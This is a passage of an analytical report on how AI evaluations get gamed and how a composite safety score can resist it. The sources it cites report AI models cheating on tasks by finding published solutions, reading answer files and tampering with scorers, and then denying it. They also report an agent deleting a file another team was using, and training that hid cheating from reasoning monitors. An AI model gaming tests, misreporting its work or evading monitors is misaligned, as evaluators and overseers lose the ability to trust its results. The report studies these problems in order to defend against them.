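
The best-documented dispute about gaming concerns Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard run by LMArena. Users compare replies from two unnamed AI models and vote for the better one, and a statistical method converts the votes into scores. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed 2 million of these comparisons, covering 243 AI models, and found that Meta had tested 27 private versions in the run-up to Llama 4's release. Companies could test several versions privately and choose the one whose score would be published.

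*The Leaderboard Illusion* simulated the benefit of testing several versions and found that the best of 20 would score about 50 points higher than a single version. Elsewhere, the paper gives a gain of about 100 points for just 10. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and argues that it disappears as new users vote.

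The two sides make different assumptions about the versions. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical objection to the simulation, assumes that the versions are identical, so their scores differ only by chance. A score based on 3,000 votes has a standard error of about 6 points, so the highest-scoring of 50 identical versions would score about 14 points too high, which is close to LMArena's figure. Singh and colleagues assume that the versions differ in quality. A gain of 50 points from 20 versions requires their scores to have a standard deviation of about 27 points.

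Real submissions provide some evidence for both effects. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of an AI model, which scored 1052 and 1069, and four other AI models scored between them. The gap is about 1.1 standard errors, so LMArena is right to call it noise. Two different versions of a larger AI model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine others between them. That gap is about 2.2 standard errors, so their true scores probably differ, but one pair is weak evidence of how much versions usually differ.

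New votes remove the luck from the winning version's score but not any real advantage it has over the other versions. LMArena considers this a benefit, because the leaderboard helps companies find their best AI model. That is true if the version users prefer in the Arena is also better elsewhere. The software developer Simon Willison objected that LMArena's first reply didn't address the incentive to submit dozens of versions and publish only the winner.

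A ranking is distorted most when only some developers can choose among many versions. Singh and colleagues found no private versions from academic laboratories and suspect that only some companies knew they could submit them. LMArena says that its policy has been public since March 2024 and that anyone can submit as many versions as its capacity allows. Both sides have a stake in the dispute, since LMArena runs the leaderboard and several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose AI models compete on it.

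How much a company gains by choosing its best-scoring version depends on how noisy the composite score is. If random test errors make up a tenth of the score's variance, the best-scoring of 27 equally safe versions will look about 0.6 standard deviations safer than it is. The evaluator can avoid this error by rerunning all the tests on the version the company releases.

### Training towards a test

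Singh and colleagues also tested the effect of training on data from the leaderboard. They kept total training fixed and increased the share of Arena data from 0% to 70%. The win rate on ArenaHard, a benchmark of 500 prompts with an AI judge, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but there was little benefit on other tasks.

LMArena objects that ArenaHard isn't Chatbot Arena and involves no human votes, so the experiment doesn't show that an Arena score would double. That is a fair objection to the claim about the leaderboard, but the experiment still shows that a developer can raise a signal far more than it improves the AI model in general. Singh and colleagues point out that ArenaHard has a 98.6% correlation with the leaderboard, but a correlation across existing AI models doesn't guarantee that training to raise one score will raise the other. The evaluator's weights depend on the same kind of correlation.

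Evidence from a wider set of benchmarks is less clear. Ho and colleagues used the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index to look for gaming. They called a benchmark "optimised-for" if any of eight leading AI developers had published a result on it. Using benchmarks from 2024 or later, they estimated each AI model's ability once from nine optimised-for benchmarks and once from ten others. They added a shared benchmark to both sets to put the estimates on the same scale, and repeated the comparison with different shared benchmarks.

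Ability was 0.12 units higher on the optimised-for benchmarks, equal to about a fifth of a year of progress at the estimated rate of 0.55 units a year for leading AI models. A test that divided the benchmarks at random 100 times for each shared benchmark gave p-values from 0.1 to 0.37, so the gap was not statistically significant.

This result makes very large and widespread gaming less likely, but the test would miss a lot:

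- Publishing a result on a benchmark doesn't mean that a company trained for it, and a company can train for a benchmark without publishing a result.
- With only 19 benchmarks, random divisions produce sizeable gaps of their own, so a moderate effect wouldn't stand out.
- The test averages over all AI models. If a few developers gamed heavily and the rest didn't, the average gap could be small while the ranking changed a lot.
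- When they collected the data, Ho and colleagues avoided AI models that were heavily optimised for a particular benchmark. This makes sense for an index of ability, but it removes some of the clearest cases.

### AI models that cheat on their own

An AI model can game a test even if its developer doesn't. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, ran 22 AI models on 23 cybersecurity tasks with three sets of instructions, and audited all 1,518 runs. With the ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average, but 37.1% of the passes involved cheating. Without those passes, the average was 26.1%. Some models cheated by searching the internet for published solutions, and others by reading the answer from the test system's files.

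All but one of the AI models cheated, which inflated their results by up to a factor of five. This changed the ranking because the factor differed between models. Suppose one model passes 50% of the tasks but honestly solves only 10%, while another passes 40%, all honestly. The test ranks the first model higher, although the second honestly solves four times as many tasks.

Telling the AI models not to cheat helped only partly. Under the strictest instructions, which listed forbidden methods and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, the cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. However, eight models still got passes by cheating, and four cheated more with anti-cheating instructions than without. Cheating also shifted from web searches to probing the test system. Asking models afterwards whether they cheated is no more reliable. The UK's AI Security Institute found that five leading models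 all cheated on cyber tasks and that most denied it (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It gives the share of runs with cheating for 20 AI models, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one case, an agent asked to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was still using. The rates below for the Claude models, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

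| AI model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

These tasks are not safety tests, and a low rate could partly mean that an AI model recognised the scenarios as tests. Still, the differences are so large that any battery with automatically scored tasks probably inflates some AI models' scores much more than others'. The evaluator can't correct for this with one adjustment per company, because Google's three AI models in the table range from 8.0% to 62.8%.

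### Training that hides the signal

Training can also ruin a signal by accident. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which Google unintentionally applied a penalty for shortcuts to an AI model's written reasoning. The run was small and did not contribute to any released AI model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

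During the run, terms related to cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning. But features of the solutions that suggest cheating became 26% more frequent, and the share of cheating that went unmentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a similar run where the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning, mentions stayed about the same. The comparison suggests that the penalty caused the fall in mentions, but not necessarily the rise in cheating.

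If the amount of cheating also rose by 26%, there were 126 cases at the end for every 100 at the start. The reasoning mentioned the cheating in about 89 of the 100 cases and 80 of the 126. Despite this rise, a monitor that reads the reasoning would have shown a 10% fall in cheating, and one that counts suspicious terms would have shown a 61% fall.

A composite score would inherit this error. Suppose an evaluator fits a score to conversations from before the penalty, and the count of suspicious terms gets a large positive weight because it predicts cheating well. After the penalty, the same weight lowers the score of a model that cheats more. Keeping the monitors out of training reduces this risk, but the developer then can't use them to train away the behaviour they detect.

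### Secret and changing tests

Secrecy makes it harder to train towards a test. Gray Swan, for example, doesn't publish its test questions, so that they stay out of training data. But questions become less secret with use, because an evaluator usually has to send them to the AI company's servers. Singh and colleagues note that companies serving models from their own servers can collect every prompt that Arena users send to those models. Secrecy also doesn't stop an AI model from recognising a test or finding a loophole in it.

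The other drawback is that outsiders can't check a secret test for mistakes or bias. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) discusses the risks of relying on evaluators that hide all or part of their process. It also warns that constantly collecting new questions doesn't fully solve the problem, because AI models can still overfit to the formats and topics popular on Chatbot Arena.

Regularly replacing the tests takes a lot of work with a fitted score, because each weight belongs to a particular test. If the evaluator replaces a test, she has to run the old and new versions on the same AI models to check that they measure the same thing. If they don't, she needs results on the new test for all 40 AI models, and some of the older models may no longer be available.

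She could instead announce ten tests and draw some at random for each release. Suppose the tests are unrelated, each has a correlation of 0.3 with the outcome, and the developer has to game each one separately at a cost of 1. The developer doesn't know which tests will count, so it puts less effort into each:

| Tests drawn | Rise in score from gaming (standard deviations) | Outcome variation explained without gaming |
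|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 9% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 45% |
| 10 | 1.0 | 90% |

In this example, whenever gaming falls, accuracy falls by the same proportion. Random draws also work poorly with a sparse score, because a developer who can guess which few tests predict harm will concentrate on those.

### Refitting the weights

If gaming has made a test less informative, refitting on newer AI models will reduce its weight. The developers will then react to the new weights. Suppose a signal measures safety perfectly until someone games it, and safety has a variance of 1 across AI models. A weight of w leads each developer to raise the signal by w/c, and 1/c also has a variance of 1 and is unrelated to safety. The evaluator subtracts the average rise, so only differences between developers matter. The expected squared error is then

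(1 − w)² + w⁴

The first part is the cost of giving the signal too little weight, and the second comes from gaming. If the evaluator refits after each reaction, the new weight is 1/(1 + w²), where w is the previous one:

| Stage | Weight | Error after developers react |
|---|---|---|
| Original fit | 1.00 | 1.000 |
| First refit | 0.50 | 0.313 |
| Second refit | 0.80 | 0.450 |
| Third refit | 0.61 | 0.291 |
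| Where refitting settles | 0.68 | 0.318 |
| Best fixed weight | 0.59 | 0.289 |

The original fit looks perfect on the old data, but once developers react, it does no better than predicting the average for everyone. The first refit lowers the weight too much, the second raises it too much, and later ones gradually settle at 0.68. The evaluator would do better still by committing to a weight of 0.59, even though refitting to newer data would always give a higher one.

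*Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2022) shows in a general model that a decision maker should commit to giving manipulable data less weight than the best prediction would require, because a lower weight leads to less manipulation. Stopping threshold gradient descent earlier has a similar effect, since it keeps the weights small. But cross-validation on data from before the score existed won't choose the earlier stopping point, because those data contain no reaction to the score.

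Smaller weights help only if the stakes depend on the size of the score, for example if a higher predicted harm rate leads to stricter limits. If developers care only about rank, halving every weight doesn't change their incentives. Refitting also requires new outcomes each time. An evaluator who started with 40 AI models may have to wait years for enough new models, and by then developers may have changed their methods again.

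### Weights set by the cost of manipulation

Even when only rank matters, the evaluator can move weight from tests that are easy to game to tests that are hard to game. Suppose two unrelated tests predict the outcome equally well, but the difficulty of gaming is 1 for the first and 0.25 for the second. With weights of 0.5 each, gaming raises the score by 1.25 points. Weights of 0.8 and 0.2 reduce the rise to 0.80, the smallest possible for weights that sum to 1. Without gaming, however, the new score explains only 74% as much of the variation in the outcome as the equally weighted score.

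Threshold gradient descent needs only a small change to do this. Σ wⱼ²/cⱼ is a ridge penalty that is larger for signals that are easier to game. Multiplying each standardised signal by √cⱼ before fitting has nearly the same effect at τ = 0. In the example, the easier-to-game test's multiplier is 0.5, so its first gradient is half as large as the other test's. When converted back to the original signals, the first-round weights are in the ratio 4 to 1, the same as 0.8 and 0.2. At any τ above 0.5, the easier-to-game test doesn't enter the score in the first round.

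The hard part is estimating how much work it takes to game each signal. The evaluator could ask a separate team to raise each signal without improving the AI model's behaviour, and record their effort. Doing this for 500 tests would be very expensive, so she might do it only for the tests that a first fit selects. The estimates would also become outdated when someone discovers a new way to game a test.

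### Measuring cheating directly

Some gaming leaves evidence that a battery can include as another signal. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants loopholes in computer tasks so that a program can detect when an AI agent uses one. Detection then doesn't depend on human inspection or an AI judge, both of which can miss cheating. But this measures only how often an agent uses the planted loopholes, and developers could train their agents to avoid those but not others.

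A fitted score can use a cheating rate even if the rate doesn't predict the outcome by itself. Suppose an AI model's pass rate is the share of tasks it solved honestly plus the share it passed by cheating. Suppose also that the two shares vary equally across models and are unrelated, and that the outcome depends only on the honest share. The pass rate alone then explains half of the variation in the outcome. If the battery also includes the cheating rate, the score can subtract it from the pass rate and explain all the variation.

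Threshold gradient descent would find this combination. The cheating rate starts with a gradient of zero, so an analyst who first keeps only the signals that correlate with the outcome would discard it. As the weight on the pass rate grows, the residuals start to correlate negatively with the cheating rate. At τ = 1 with tiny steps, the cheating rate enters the score once the weight on the standardised pass rate reaches 0.41. Restricting the score to non-negative weights would keep the cheating rate out, so the evaluator should exempt signals included as corrections from that restriction.

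### Checks against real use

The most direct check is to compare each new AI model's predicted harm with the harm measured after its release. If only one developer games the score, its models will tend to cause more harm than predicted. Unlike the other remedies, this check doesn't require the evaluator to know which trick the developer used.

However, the check is slow. Suppose the score normally explains half of the variation in harm, and one developer's gaming makes its AI models look half a standard deviation safer. Their harm will then exceed the prediction by about 0.35 standard deviations on average, but predictions typically miss by 0.71 even without gaming. The evaluator would need about 16 unrelated AI models from that developer before the gap reached two standard errors, and more if the models are closely related. With thousands of labelled conversations, she could detect a failing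 monitor much sooner, as long as reviewers also read some conversations that the monitor didn't flag.

The harm has also already happened by the time anyone measures it. A company could release an AI model to a small share of users first, but rare harms might not appear among them. And if the company measures the outcome itself, it can game that too, for example by training its AI model to score well on the grader that counts harmful replies. An outside group would need a random sample of real conversations and a grading method that the company doesn't use in training.
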